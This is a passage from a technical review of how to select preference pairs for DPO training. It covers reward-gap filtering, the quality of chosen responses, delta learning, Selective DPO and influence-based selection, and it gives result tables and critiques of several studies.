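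They describe BeeS as a strict rule that ranks a pair low when either gap is low, but this holds only when the gap is very low. A gap of −2 or less gives a score of zero for almost any value of the other gap. At higher values, a large gap can make up for a small one. For example, values of 0.95 and 0.3 combine to 0.89, almost the same as two values of 0.75, which combine to 0.90.

The gaps are worth combining because they are weakly correlated, as Deng and colleagues found on four datasets. If they always agreed, using both would add nothing. But two accurate measures of the same difference in quality should agree fairly often, so the weak correlation also suggests that at least one of them is a poor measure. Even two external reward models with similar RewardBench results disagreed about many of the pairs that one of them had picked for their large gap.

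### Results with 2,000 pairs

In the first experiments, Deng and colleagues selected 2,000 pairs from each of three datasets and trained Llama-3.2-3B on them. For each kind of gap, they tried the pairs with the largest gaps, a random sample of pairs with gaps between −1 and 1, and the pairs with the most negative gaps. The table gives win rates in per cent, as judged by GPT-4.

| Training pairs | TL;DR | HH | UltraFeedback |
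|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.50 | 84.25 | 82.86 |
| External gap, largest | 66.25 | 82.25 | 91.18 |
| External gap, near zero | 42.00 | 76.50 | 73.29 |
| External gap, most negative | 22.00 | 69.75 | 25.84 |
| Implicit gap, largest | 30.75 | 92.25 | 89.81 |
| Implicit gap, near zero | 43.00 | 81.25 | 77.14 |
| Implicit gap, most negative | 19.75 | 32.00 | 37.02 |
| BeeS | 83.25 | 90.25 | 91.68 |
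| Full dataset | 36.75 | 92.00 | 80.99 |

On TL;DR, the model trained on BeeS's selection won 83.25% of comparisons, while the model trained on the full dataset won only 36.75%. Some of that difference is not due to which pairs BeeS selected, because a model trained on 2,000 random pairs also beat the full-dataset model, by almost 10 points. The random-pair and full-dataset runs each made two passes over their data, so the run on all 92,858 pairs took about 46 times as many steps and may have trained for too long. Stopping it early would have given a fairer baseline.

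On HH, the model trained on BeeS's selection, about 2% of the pairs, scored slightly below the model trained on the full dataset. With 400 test prompts, the difference could easily be chance, and matching the full dataset with so few pairs is still useful. Selecting by external gap did slightly worse than selecting at random, which could also be chance, but the reward model clearly didn't help. Deng and colleagues suspect that HH's preferences were too unlike the reward model's training data.

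The implicit gap failed more badly on TL;DR, where training on the pairs with the largest gaps did 16 points worse than training on random pairs. Surprisingly, adding this gap to the external one raised the win rate from 66% to 83%. Perhaps many of the pairs with large implicit gaps had negative external gaps, and the combination removed them. Each gap failed on a different dataset, so someone with a new dataset would not know in advance which one to trust.

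Pairs with negative gaps gave the worst result for both kinds of gap on all three datasets, which supports discarding them. The evidence on close pairs is weaker, because the near-zero group includes pairs with slightly negative gaps, whose labels are more likely to be wrong.

Selection can also greatly reduce performance. Deng and colleagues tried a third measure, the difference in how much the prompt helps a model predict each of the two responses. Training on the pairs with the largest difference gave win rates of 1.75% on TL;DR and 11.25% on HH.

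### A tenth of UltraFeedback

Deng and colleagues next tested larger models on a harder benchmark, AlpacaEval 2. They selected 6,000 pairs, about 10% of the data, from UltraFeedback and from Llama-UltraFeedback, in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote the responses. They used these pairs to train two versions of Llama-3-8B, the Instruct model and a base model with some supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example responses. The table gives the length-controlled win rates.

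| Training pairs | UltraFeedback, Base | UltraFeedback, Instruct | Llama-UltraFeedback, Base | Llama-UltraFeedback, Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 9.61 | 22.92 | 9.61 | 22.92 |
| Random | 12.33 | 22.74 | 11.58 | 31.51 |
| External gap, largest | 16.61 | 26.28 | 21.11 | 35.10 |
| Implicit gap, largest | 19.33 | 29.71 | 18.88 | 33.71 |
| BeeS | 19.53 | 30.03 | 21.67 | 36.36 |
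| Full dataset | 17.32 | 28.64 | 19.92 | 32.31 |

BeeS beat the full dataset in all four columns, by 1.4 to 4.1 points. The gain of about 4 points that Deng and colleagues highlight is in the raw win rate, which is not adjusted for length. The random subsets did worse than the full dataset here, so training for fewer steps can't explain BeeS's gains.

The case for combining the gaps is weaker. BeeS beat the better single gap by only 0.2 to 1.3 points, and Deng and colleagues ran each configuration once. But the implicit gap did better on UltraFeedback and the external gap did better on Llama-UltraFeedback, so with BeeS they again did not have to choose between the two.

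The benefit varied between models. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, the length-controlled win rate was 26.0% with BeeS and 18.0% with the full dataset. On Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, it was 46.2% compared with 39.7%, and on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model it was about 50% with either.

Lowering $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.01 improved training on small subsets. With the lower $\beta$, 3,000 Llama-UltraFeedback pairs chosen by BeeS worked as well as the full set of almost 60,000. But when Deng and colleagues used the same $\beta$ on the 6,000 UltraFeedback pairs with the largest external or implicit reward gaps, the models sometimes produced repeated or garbled text, and their win rates fell by more than 10 points.

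In the Mistral run, the average log-probability of the chosen responses fell from −400 to −1400 and that of the rejected ones from −600 to −4600. Even at $\beta=0.01$, this gives an average implicit gap of about 30, and a gap of 3 is enough to reduce a pair's weight to 0.05. This is an example of the unlimited growth that separable data allow. The log-probabilities fell less with a lower learning rate or a single pass over the data.

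### Selection in repeated rounds

Iterative DPO alternates between training and collecting new data. In each round, the current policy writes several responses to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and DPO trains on pairs made of the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses. Each pair therefore already has the largest reward gap available for its prompt.

Deng and colleagues tested this with three rounds of 20,000 prompts, keeping 5,000 pairs in each round. After the third round, the length-controlled win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct was 48.5% with BeeS and 44.5% without it. For the base model it was 32.3% with BeeS and 29.0% without, although BeeS had been slightly behind after the first round. They attribute the gain to filtering out ambiguous pairs, which often come from poor prompts for which even the best and worst responses are close. Compute falls by less than the number of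 training pairs does, because the policy still has to write five responses to each of the 20,000 prompts, and the reward model has to score them.

*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, published in 2026 but based on runs from 2024, varies the minimum rating gap between chosen and rejected responses in Direct Nash Optimization, a form of iterative DPO. The policy was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For each prompt, GPT-4o rated five responses from the policy and one written by GPT-4o itself, on a scale from 0 to 6. The chosen response needed a rating of at least 5, and the rejected response had to be rated lower than the chosen one by at least the minimum gap.

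| Minimum gap | Pairs | Average rating, chosen | Average rating, rejected | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148,764 | 5.78 | 3.70 | 36.60 |
| 2 | 55,402 | 5.81 | 3.39 | 37.72 |
| 3 | 24,926 | 5.79 | 2.01 | 38.99 |
| 4 | 13,575 | 5.82 | 1.42 | 37.38 |
| 5 | 1,815 | 5.97 | 0.92 | 38.13 |

All five runs beat the starting model's 31.7%, and they are within 2.4 points of one another, although the largest dataset has 82 times as many pairs as the smallest. The reward gap may matter little, or larger gaps may help but the loss of data cancels the benefit. The sweep can't separate these explanations because the number of pairs changes with the threshold.

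It also doesn't show whether filtering is better than using all the pairs, since none of the five runs did that. Rosset and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2024, made that comparison and found that filtering helped.

Other choices in the pipeline mattered more than the threshold. A separate run with the same minimum gap of 2 but different pair-building and training code reached 43.9%, 6 points above its counterpart in the table. Each result comes from a single run, and GPT-4o was also the judge, so small differences mean little.

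The table's middle columns show, though, that raising the threshold made the rejected responses much worse but left the chosen ones almost unchanged, because every chosen response needed a rating of at least 5. The policy hardly benefited from the higher threshold.

### Is it the gap or the chosen response?

Pairs with large reward gaps usually also have better chosen responses, so a gain from selecting them could come from the gap or from the quality of the chosen responses. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that it comes mostly from the quality of the chosen responses.

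Their theory supposes that, for a given prompt, chosen responses come from a distribution $\pi_w$ and rejected ones independently from $\pi_l$. Take two responses $a$ and $b$. Pairs with $a$ chosen and $b$ rejected then occur in proportion to $\pi_w(a)\pi_l(b)$, and pairs with the opposite label in proportion to $\pi_w(b)\pi_l(a)$. The DPO loss is lowest when the implicit gap between $a$ and $b$ equals the logarithm of the ratio of these two frequencies. This is true for every pair of responses if

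$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y|x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y|x)}{\pi_l(y|x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x).$$

The result holds without assuming the Bradley-Terry model. Pan and colleagues conclude from it that the chosen responses limit how good the policy can become. When $\beta=1$ and the rejected responses come from the reference model, the formula reduces to $\pi_w$, so the policy learns exactly the distribution of the chosen responses. They also argue that changing the rejected responses matters little if the change affects only responses that are rarely chosen.

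But DPO seldom uses $\beta=1$. Suppose the reference model gives a good answer 20% of the time, the rejected responses come from it, and 30% of the chosen responses are good. At $\beta=1$, the ideal policy gives a good answer 30% of the time. At $\beta=0.1$, the value Pan and colleagues used in their experiments, the ratio of chosen to rejected probabilities is raised to the tenth power, and the ideal policy gives a good answer 98% of the time. With enough data, the formula therefore allows a policy far better than the responses it learned from.

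The experiments are more persuasive. Pan and colleagues gathered responses to each UltraFeedback prompt from several sources, scored them with a reward model and sorted them into five quality levels. They then trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model that has had supervised fine-tuning but no preference training, on different combinations of these levels. Before this training, the model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 12.7%. The table gives the win rates afterwards, averaged over three runs.

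| Quality of the response that varies | Worst | Low | Medium | High | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected varies (chosen is always best) | 36.5 | 34.5 | 34.2 | 33.6 | – |
| Chosen varies (rejected is always worst) | – | 25.8 | 26.7 | 30.9 | 36.5 |

Replacing high-quality rejected responses with the worst ones lowered the average score of rejected responses by 5.3 points and raised the win rate by 2.9. Replacing low-quality chosen responses with the best ones raised the average score of chosen responses by 4.0 points and the win rate by 10.7. Better chosen responses also widen the reward gap, but the first result shows that widening the gap alone improves the win rate much less.

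To check this, Pan and colleagues built datasets with nearly equal gaps but different chosen responses. Using higher-quality chosen responses raised the win rate from 24.3% to 33.0% when the gap was large and from 21.3% to 28.4% when it was small. They then kept the chosen responses identical and changed only the rejected ones. Widening the average gap from 1.9 to 3.5 added 1.4 points to the win rate, and widening it from 1.3 to 4.5 added 0.8.

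Supervised fine-tuning on the best responses alone reached 35.8%, almost as high as the 36.5% DPO reached with the worst responses as rejected. On Open Assistant 2, a smaller dataset, DPO had a somewhat clearer lead, with 20.9% against 18.7%.

Pan and colleagues give a theoretical explanation for a related case, in which the current policy keeps generating new rejected responses. Near the start of training, all pairs have a weight of about one half and the gradients from the policy's own samples average to zero, which leaves mainly the gradient for imitating the chosen responses. In their test of this version, DPO reached 37.6%.

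On-policy responses had a larger effect than the reward gap. Using them for 10% of the prompts raised the win rate from 34.5% to 39.4% when the chosen responses were the best available, but only from 25.8% to 27.7% when the chosen responses were weaker.

These results suggest another explanation for the success of BeeS. A pair with a large external gap probably has a better chosen response than average, so BeeS may work partly by selecting good responses. Selecting pairs by the chosen response's score alone would be a simple test of this.

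### Learning from pairs of weak responses

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) show in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a model can learn from responses worse than its own, so the quality of the chosen responses is not all that matters. They removed from UltraFeedback every response by a model about as strong as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or stronger, and trained Llama models on the rest. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1. DPO on the same responses, paired with worse ones, raised it to 64.5.

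Geng and colleagues illustrated the mechanism with a toy experiment. They took Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which used an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer, and trained it on responses with fewer headings.

| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings chosen over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings chosen over 3 | 1.1 |
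| DPO, 3 headings chosen over 3 | 6.1 |

Imitation moved the model towards using three headings, while DPO trained it to favour more headings over fewer. The model ended up making almost every word a heading. Pan and colleagues prove that DPO can't raise the probability of a response that is absent from the dataset, but their proof assumes that each response's probability can be adjusted separately. In a real model, responses share parameters, and here answers with dozens of headings became typical although the training data contained none. The result also shows a risk of training on such pairs, which indicated that more headings were better but not when to stop adding them.

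The largest experiment started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the same model that Pan and colleagues used. Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, which is about as strong as the starting model on average, wrote all the chosen responses, and Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct wrote the rejected ones. Nobody checked which response was better, though GPT-4o's judgments matched the assumed order 80.5% of the time. DPO on these pairs raised the average over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. The original Tülu 3 preference data, which has responses from much larger models and labels from GPT-4o, raised it to 63.0.

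Geng and colleagues explain this with a simple classifier. A student with some weights learns to prefer the labels of one teacher to those of a weaker one. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines of the angles between the true weights and those of the student, the better teacher and the weaker teacher. With enough dimensions and a suitable training length, the student improves if

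$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0 s,$$

where $s$ measures how far the difference between the teachers' errors points in the same direction as the student's own errors. Take cosines of 0.8 for the student and 0.4 and 0.2 for the teachers, which correspond to accuracies of about 80%, 63% and 56%. The left side is then 0.072, and the student improves as long as $s$ is below 0.09.

For randomly chosen teachers in a high-dimensional space, $s$ is close to zero, so two poor teachers can nearly always improve a good student. But language models learn from much of the same text and may well share errors, so the assumption that teachers are random is the one most likely to fail in practice.

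Geng and colleagues tested how large the difference in quality between responses has to be. They made 21 datasets, one for each pair of seven Qwen models, and always labelled the larger model's response as preferred. GPT-4o rated each model's responses from 1 to 5. Benchmark performance rose with the average difference in rating up to about 0.55 and then levelled off. Some of the rise may come from cleaner labels, because the larger model's response is more consistently the better one when the average difference is greater.

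The policy became worse than its starting model when the 72-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen responses and a 32- or 14-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected ones. DPO lowered the probability of both the chosen and the rejected responses, and Geng and colleagues suspect that this is especially harmful when even the rejected response is better than what the policy would write.

Raising the quality of the chosen responses helped until they were about as good as the starting model's, after which further improvements made little difference. Chosen responses from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which is much weaker than the starting model, gave smaller gains than the others.

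This seems to contradict Pan and colleagues, who saw steady gains from improving the chosen responses with the same starting model. One possible reason is that many of UltraFeedback's responses come from 2023 models and may be weaker than the starting model's own, in which case both studies' findings suggest that improving them would help. Another possible reason is that the studies used different tests. Pan and colleagues draw their conclusion mainly from AlpacaEval 2, where the judge compares whole answers, while most of the 11 benchmarks in the other study measure knowledge, mathematics, coding and similar skills. In both studies, widening the gap stopped helping once it was large enough.

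### Which of many samples to reject

With on-policy data, researchers can vary the chosen and rejected responses while the same model writes both. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, began with the usual practice of sampling several responses to a prompt and pairing the best with the worst according to a reward model. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 45.2% with 5 samples per prompt to 46.9% with 20, then fell to 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400, even though more samples should give better chosen responses and wider reward gaps.

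To find the cause, Xiao and colleagues sampled 200 responses to each prompt and calculated the mean and standard deviation of their rewards. They selected the best response, the worst, and those closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations on either side of it. These seven responses form 21 possible pairings, and the researchers trained four models on each. The table shows the results for pairings in which the best response was the chosen one.

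| Rejected response | Llama-3-8B base | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Mistral-7B base | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst of 200 | 16.8 | 43.1 | 15.9 | 33.5 |
| 2 standard deviations below mean | 19.1 | 48.1 | 19.6 | 34.2 |
| 1 below | 18.6 | 47.8 | 17.3 | 31.7 |
| Mean | 17.8 | 47.7 | 17.3 | 28.9 |
| 1 above | 17.6 | 38.1 | 16.1 | 23.3 |
| 2 above | 10.6 | 25.9 | 8.0 | 19.8 |

The response two standard deviations below the mean was the best one to reject for all four models. Xiao and colleagues call this position crucial, but that is too strong for the Llama models, where rejecting a response of average quality worked almost as well. It is clearer that both extremes are worse. Rejecting a response nearly as good as the chosen one hurts performance badly, and rejecting the very worst response usually hurts it less.

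The other pairs help to separate the gap from the quality of the responses. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, keep the gap at two standard deviations and move both responses up together. The win rate is 38.8% when the chosen response is average, 43.7% when it is one standard deviation above the mean and 47.8% when it is two above. Now keep the chosen response at two above. Gaps of two, three and four standard deviations all give about 48%, and only a gap of one is much worse, at 34.6%. So quality mattered a great deal once the gap was large enough, as Pan and colleagues found, and it went on mattering well above the model's own average. (Mistral-7B-Instruct is an exception, with its best result at the middle level when the gap is fixed at two.)

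The results also support delta learning. The win rate rose from 23.8% before training to 29.6% after, even though the chosen responses were one standard deviation below the mean and the rejected responses were two below.

The worst response makes a poor rejected one. Xiao and colleagues observed that pairing the best response with the worst gave the lowest training loss but not the best policy, which suggests overfitting. They also argue that the DPO loss saturates because the reward gap between the two responses grows with the number of samples. But the loss doesn't include external rewards, and every pair's implicit reward gap starts at zero, however large the external gap is. The loss can therefore saturate only later in training, if the policy learns to separate these pairs very quickly.

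Another possibility is that the worst of 200 responses shows a failure that the policy rarely produces, so learning to avoid it would do little for the policy's usual answers. This would fit the evidence from Zhou and colleagues' weighting method that pairs help most when the policy might write the rejected response itself.

The choice of $\beta$ may also contribute. Xiao and colleagues used 0.01 for three of the models and 0.1 for Mistral-7B-Instruct, the only model for which rejecting the worst response lowered the score by less than a point. A small $\beta$ lets the policy move far from its reference model, and Deng and colleagues' models also broke down at 0.01 when trained on the pairs with the largest gaps. Repeating the best-worst experiment at several values of $\beta$ would show how much of the problem $\beta$ explains.

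As a remedy, Xiao and colleagues propose taking the best of all the samples as the chosen response and the worst of only five as the rejected one. They use the worst of five to approximate a response two standard deviations below the mean reward. If rewards are normally distributed, the worst of five is on average only about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, but that is within the range that worked well for most of the models. With this rule, performance generally rose as the number of samples grew from 5 to 200.

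The improvement of about 4 points took 80 times as much sampling. With 400 samples per prompt, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 49.1% when the rejected response was two standard deviations below the mean, compared with 45.2% when the pair was the best and worst of five samples. "SimPO: Simple Preference Optimization with a Reference-Free Reward" had already reported 48.2% for DPO with five samples in 2024.

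## Selecting pairs by how difficult the model finds them

Several methods published since 2025 measure how difficult each pair is for a particular model. Most of the scores in the last section come from a reward model or from raters, so a pair gets the same score whichever model trains on it. But a pair that is too difficult for a small model may be useful for training a larger one. The methods keep different pairs. One discards the pairs that are most difficult for the model, another keeps only the pairs with the smallest implicit gaps, and a third removes both extremes.

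### Leaving out the hardest pairs

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, first checked whether some pairs are consistently harder than others. (They are a different group from Gao, Alon and Metzler, who ran the noise experiments.) They define a pair's learned step as the earliest training step after which its implicit reward gap stays above 0.4. They measure it only on held-out pairs, so it doesn't depend on when a pair appears in training. At $\beta=0.01$, which they use for training, a gap of 0.4 means training has raised the chosen response's log-probability by 40 relative to the rejected one's.

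They followed 300 UltraFeedback pairs through ten runs with each of four models, varying the training data and random seed between runs. The learned steps ranged from 1 to 948, and the models learned the pairs in a very similar order across runs.

Computing the learned step requires testing the model after every update. Gao and colleagues therefore use a cheaper measure, the validation loss, in a method called Selective DPO:

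1. Split the dataset at random into two halves and train a model on each half with DPO.
2. Use each model to compute the DPO loss of every pair in the half it has not seen.
3. Repeat with two more random splits and average the three losses for each pair.
4. Discard the pairs with the highest average loss and train on the rest, from easiest to hardest.

For each of the four models, the average validation loss had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.93 with the average learned step. Selection requires training six models on half the data each, which takes as much computation as three ordinary runs on all of it. A 7-billion-parameter model improved somewhat when a 3-billion-parameter model ranked the pairs, but less than when it ranked them itself.

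The pairs with the highest DPO loss have the lowest implicit gap $m$, and a loss above 0.69 means the gap is negative. Selective DPO therefore ranks pairs nearly as Deng and colleagues did when they selected those with the largest implicit gaps. It differs mainly in keeping half of UltraFeedback instead of a tenth.

The table gives raw and length-controlled (LC) win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after training on UltraFeedback. SimPO and WPO are the DPO variants from the section on weighting.

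| Method | Mistral-7B, LC | Mistral-7B, raw | Llama-3-8B, LC | Llama-3-8B, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1 | 12.5 | 18.2 | 15.5 |
| DPO, labels corrected by a reward model | 15.4 | 13.1 | 19.1 | 15.9 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 20.8 | 22.0 | 20.3 |
| WPO | 24.4 | 23.7 | 23.1 | 22.2 |
| Selective DPO | 27.1 | 28.9 | 24.9 | 25.3 |

Gao and colleagues highlight Selective DPO's gain of 9 to 16 points over DPO in raw win rate. The gains in length-controlled win rate are 12.0 and 6.7 points, and they acknowledge that Selective DPO favours longer responses. On Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, it beat SimPO and WPO on raw win rate but only matched them on length-controlled win rate.

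The DPO baseline may also be weak, since Gao and colleagues took its scores from the SimPO paper. Their WPO score for Mistral-7B matches the one Zhou and colleagues reported in 2024, but ordinary DPO reached 20.6% in that study, compared with 15.1% in the SimPO paper. Against the stronger baseline, Selective DPO would gain 6.5 points. Gao and colleagues also chose to keep 50% of the pairs after seeing results on the AlpacaEval 2 prompts, although a different judge scored those results.

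A better-matched comparison used the same training recipe for every run, across four models and two datasets, UltraFeedback and Argilla-dpo-mix-7k, a cleaner set of about 7,000 pairs. Training on only the easier pairs beat training on all pairs in every case. Shuffling the easier pairs worked about as well as sorting them, so most of the benefit came from leaving out the hard pairs.

### Are the hardest pairs mislabelled?

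A pair can have a high validation loss because its label is wrong or because the pair is hard to learn. Gao and colleagues argue mainly for the second explanation. In one test, they sorted the Argilla pairs by validation loss, reversed the labels of the hardest 40%, and trained Mistral-7B on the pairs from easiest to hardest. Performance still dropped when training reached the hard pairs. Neither changing the learning rate nor mixing random pairs into each batch prevented the drop.

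The test rules out the simplest version of the label-error explanation, in which nearly all of the hardest pairs are mislabeled, but a large minority still could be. Reversing a group of labels reduces the number of errors only if more than half of them were wrong. In the earlier example with one label in five flipped, 43% of the pairs with negative gaps had flipped labels. Reversing every label in that group would raise its share of wrong labels to 57%, so performance would still suffer.

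The test is also limited because the researchers reversed labels only in the Argilla data. The drop was larger on UltraFeedback, which is known to contain labelling mistakes, than on the cleaner Argilla data.

The table's row of corrected labels is better evidence. For that row, the researchers reversed only the UltraFeedback labels that conflicted with the scores from ArmoRM, a separate reward model. This raised the length-controlled win rate by 0.3 and 0.9 points, far less than leaving out the hard pairs did. But ArmoRM also makes mistakes, so some errors must have remained, and some reversals probably introduced new ones.

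Gao and colleagues also read some of the pairs. In the three easiest, the chosen response was short and clear, while the rejected one was full of giggling and bouncing. Pairs around the 60th percentile of difficulty had correct labels but required skills such as adding very large numbers or translating Japanese into Filipino. The hardest pairs included likely label errors. For instance, one prompt asked the model to add punctuation to a line about a ferry trip. The rejected response did this, while the chosen one went on to describe the scenery of the Inside Passage.

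These examples suggest that some of the hardest pairs have wrong labels, some reward a style that most other pairs penalise, and some require skills the model lacks. To separate these causes, one could have independent judges check the hardest pairs and then train only on those whose labels they confirm. If performance still dropped, label errors could not be the reason.

Discarding difficult pairs can also remove useful training data. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Mistral-7B scored 30.4% after ordinary DPO and 14.5% after Selective DPO. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised the score to 28.6%. Part of the drop came from correct answers in the wrong format. But the other three models also scored 0.8 to 6.1 points lower with Selective DPO than with ordinary DPO. Gao and colleagues point out that mathematical pairs are often among the difficult ones.

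### Larger models can use harder pairs

If hard pairs do harm because they exceed a model's abilities, larger models should be able to use more of them. Gao and colleagues tested this with three sizes of Qwen-2.5 on the Argilla data, with ten runs for each size. They trained each model on the pairs from easiest to hardest, measured the win rate along the way, and fitted a parabola to find its peak. The fitted peak came after 64% of the data for the 3B model, 71% for the 7B model and 81% for the 14B model.

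The trend is clear, but it comes from one model family and one small dataset. The percentages also depend on the fitted curve. The models saw the pairs in order of difficulty, so using more of the data also meant training for longer, and a larger model may partly be benefiting from the extra steps. Larger models might also be less sensitive to wrong labels, in which case the same trend would appear even if label errors caused all the harm.

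The cause may not matter much to someone choosing a threshold. A share of pairs that suits one model may be wrong for another, and finding the best share requires several training runs.

### Keeping the smallest implicit gaps

Qi and colleagues keep the pairs that Selective DPO discards first. Their rule selects the pairs with the lowest signed gaps first, including any with negative gaps, which their gradient argument excludes. They don't report how many of the selected pairs had negative gaps.

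They computed the gaps with a Llama-3-8B model that had already been through several rounds of DPO, then used the selected pairs to train different models. The policies started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT and the reward models from Gemma-2-2B. The datasets were Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), UltraFeedback, and two collections of mostly machine-labelled pairs, Skywork and RLHFlow. The first four rows of the table give the policies' length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, and the last four give the reward models' accuracy on RewardBench. Every selection method kept 10% of the data.

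| Trained model and dataset | Smallest gaps | Full data | Random | Selective DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, SHP | 17.92 | 17.84 | 16.58 | 16.58 |
| Policy, Skywork | 20.56 | 18.13 | 19.60 | 17.46 |
| Policy, UltraFeedback | 18.41 | 18.44 | 17.53 | 16.69 |
| Policy, RLHFlow | 19.85 | 18.74 | 18.57 | 18.09 |
| Reward model, SHP | 70.56 | 70.08 | 68.82 | 69.23 |
| Reward model, Skywork | 75.88 | 78.12 | 71.89 | 73.06 |
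| Reward model, UltraFeedback | 73.27 | 73.91 | 70.18 | 71.93 |
| Reward model, RLHFlow | 75.24 | 75.62 | 73.92 | 75.15 |

For policies, the tenth of the data with the smallest gaps did as well as the full set or better. Random tenths also beat the full set on Skywork and almost matched it on RLHFlow. Selecting the smallest gaps added 0.9 to 1.3 points over random selection. With 805 test prompts, a difference of about a point on one dataset could easily be chance, though all four differences were in the same direction.

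For reward models, the advantage over random selection was larger, at 1.3 to 4 points, but the full data gave better results on three of the four datasets. The biggest loss was in reasoning accuracy on Skywork, which fell from 83.5% with the full data to 61.4%. Reasoning accuracy also fell on the other three datasets, by 0.9 to 7.4 points. But on the hard chat questions, the pairs with the smallest gaps gave higher accuracy than the full data on three datasets, by as much as 9 points.

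Selective DPO did worse than training on the full data in every row and, for policies, no better than random selection. This may not be a fair test, because Qi and colleagues kept only the easiest 10% of pairs, whereas Gao and colleagues kept 50% and warned that keeping too few leaves only the simplest examples. Qi and colleagues also describe the method as favouring pairs with low reward-model uncertainty, but Selective DPO doesn't use a separate reward model, so they may have tested a somewhat different rule.

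On SHP, reward model accuracy was 62.8% when training on the 5% of pairs with the lowest gaps, 70.6% with 10% and 71.1% with 15%. It then stayed between about 70% and 71% up to the full dataset. On Skywork, replacing the Llama helper with a Gemma or Tülu one lowered accuracy by only about a point. The Gemma helper gave slightly worse results than the Llama one, even though the reward model started from that same Gemma model. This rule, at least, does not seem to require a helper that closely resembles the model being trained.

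### Measuring a pair's influence

A more direct approach is to ask whether training on a pair improves the model on other pairs. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, do this with influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affects performance on a separate validation set. Measuring the effect exactly would require retraining the model once for every pair. Zhang and colleagues instead use a common approximation:

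$$\text{influence}(d) = \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{val}} \cdot \nabla_\theta \ell_d.$$

Here $\ell_d$ is the DPO loss on pair $d$, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}$ is the average loss on the validation pairs. The dot product is positive if a training step on $d$ also lowers the validation loss, and negative if the step raises it. Suppose a model has two parameters and the validation gradient is (2, 1). A pair with gradient (3, 0) has an influence of 6, and one with gradient (−2, 1) has an influence of −3.

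To find out which pairs are most useful, Zhang and colleagues took 5,000 training pairs, 3,000 validation pairs and 300 test pairs from UltraFeedback. They trained Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B with DPO for five epochs. After each epoch, they divided the training pairs into three equal groups by influence and continued training on each group separately.

Training on the pairs with the lowest influence raised the test loss and pushed the average implicit gap on the test pairs below zero. Training on the pairs with the highest influence lowered the test loss at first but then raised it, even though the average gap kept growing. Only the middle group lowered the test loss steadily. The loss and the average gap can rise together when a few gaps become very large while many others shrink. For example, two pairs with gaps of 1 have an average loss of 0.31. If the gaps change to 6 and −2, the average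 gap doubles to 2, but the average loss rises to 1.06.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the validation set, where some labels are wrong or subjective. A pair with very high influence may match the quirks of those labels instead of general preferences. They therefore keep only pairs of medium influence, a rule they call the truncated influence function.

Training on the middle group may also be more stable because many of its gradients are small. A pair's influence includes the DPO weight $\sigma(-m)$, so pairs that the model has already learned have an influence near zero, and Zhang and colleagues note that these pairs fall into the middle group. Training on the high-influence pairs with a lower learning rate would help to separate the two explanations.

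### A cheaper substitute for influence

Influence takes too long to compute for a large dataset. Even with 5,000 pairs and a model with 1 billion parameters, it took about 10 hours on one H100 processor. Zhang and colleagues replace it with two scores that need no gradients, which cuts the time to 5 minutes, excluding the time to train the models involved.

The first score, LossDiff, is a pair's loss under the current model minus its loss under a second model trained on the validation set. If the second model is one small gradient step away from the current model, this difference is approximately proportional to the pair's influence. The second score, IRM, is the pair's implicit reward gap under the current model. The combined rule, LossDiff-IRM, keeps pairs in the middle range on both scores.

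Zhang and colleagues train the model for one epoch to compute the scores, then select the pairs and retrain for two epochs. The table gives win rates for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B-Base, both trained with DPO, against their starting models on UltraFeedback's test prompts and on AlpacaEval. Qwen3-32B is the judge.

| Training pairs | Number of pairs | Llama, UltraFeedback | Llama, AlpacaEval | Qwen, UltraFeedback | Qwen, AlpacaEval |
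|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full training set | 48,908 | 77.6 | 78.4 | 61.4 | 63.9 |
| Random 64% | 31,300 | 74.8 | 75.9 | 61.5 | 64.1 |
| Middle of IRM only | 39,100 | 76.9 | 77.3 | 61.7 | 63.9 |
| Middle of LossDiff only | 39,100 | 82.4 | 84.4 | 64.7 | 68.1 |
| Selected by LossDiff-IRM | 31,300 | 84.0 | 87.1 | 67.3 | 71.5 |
| Dropped by LossDiff-IRM | 17,600 | 64.3 | 61.2 | 54.8 | 58.3 |
| Validation set | 12,227 | 72.8 | 73.3 | 61.7 | 67.8 |

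Models trained on the selected pairs scored 6 to 9 points higher than models trained on the full training set, and models trained on the dropped pairs did much worse than either. The small number of dropped pairs can't explain their poor result, because training on the validation set, an even smaller ordinary sample of UltraFeedback, gave much better models. The full training set lacks the validation labels, but adding them to the training data did not help.

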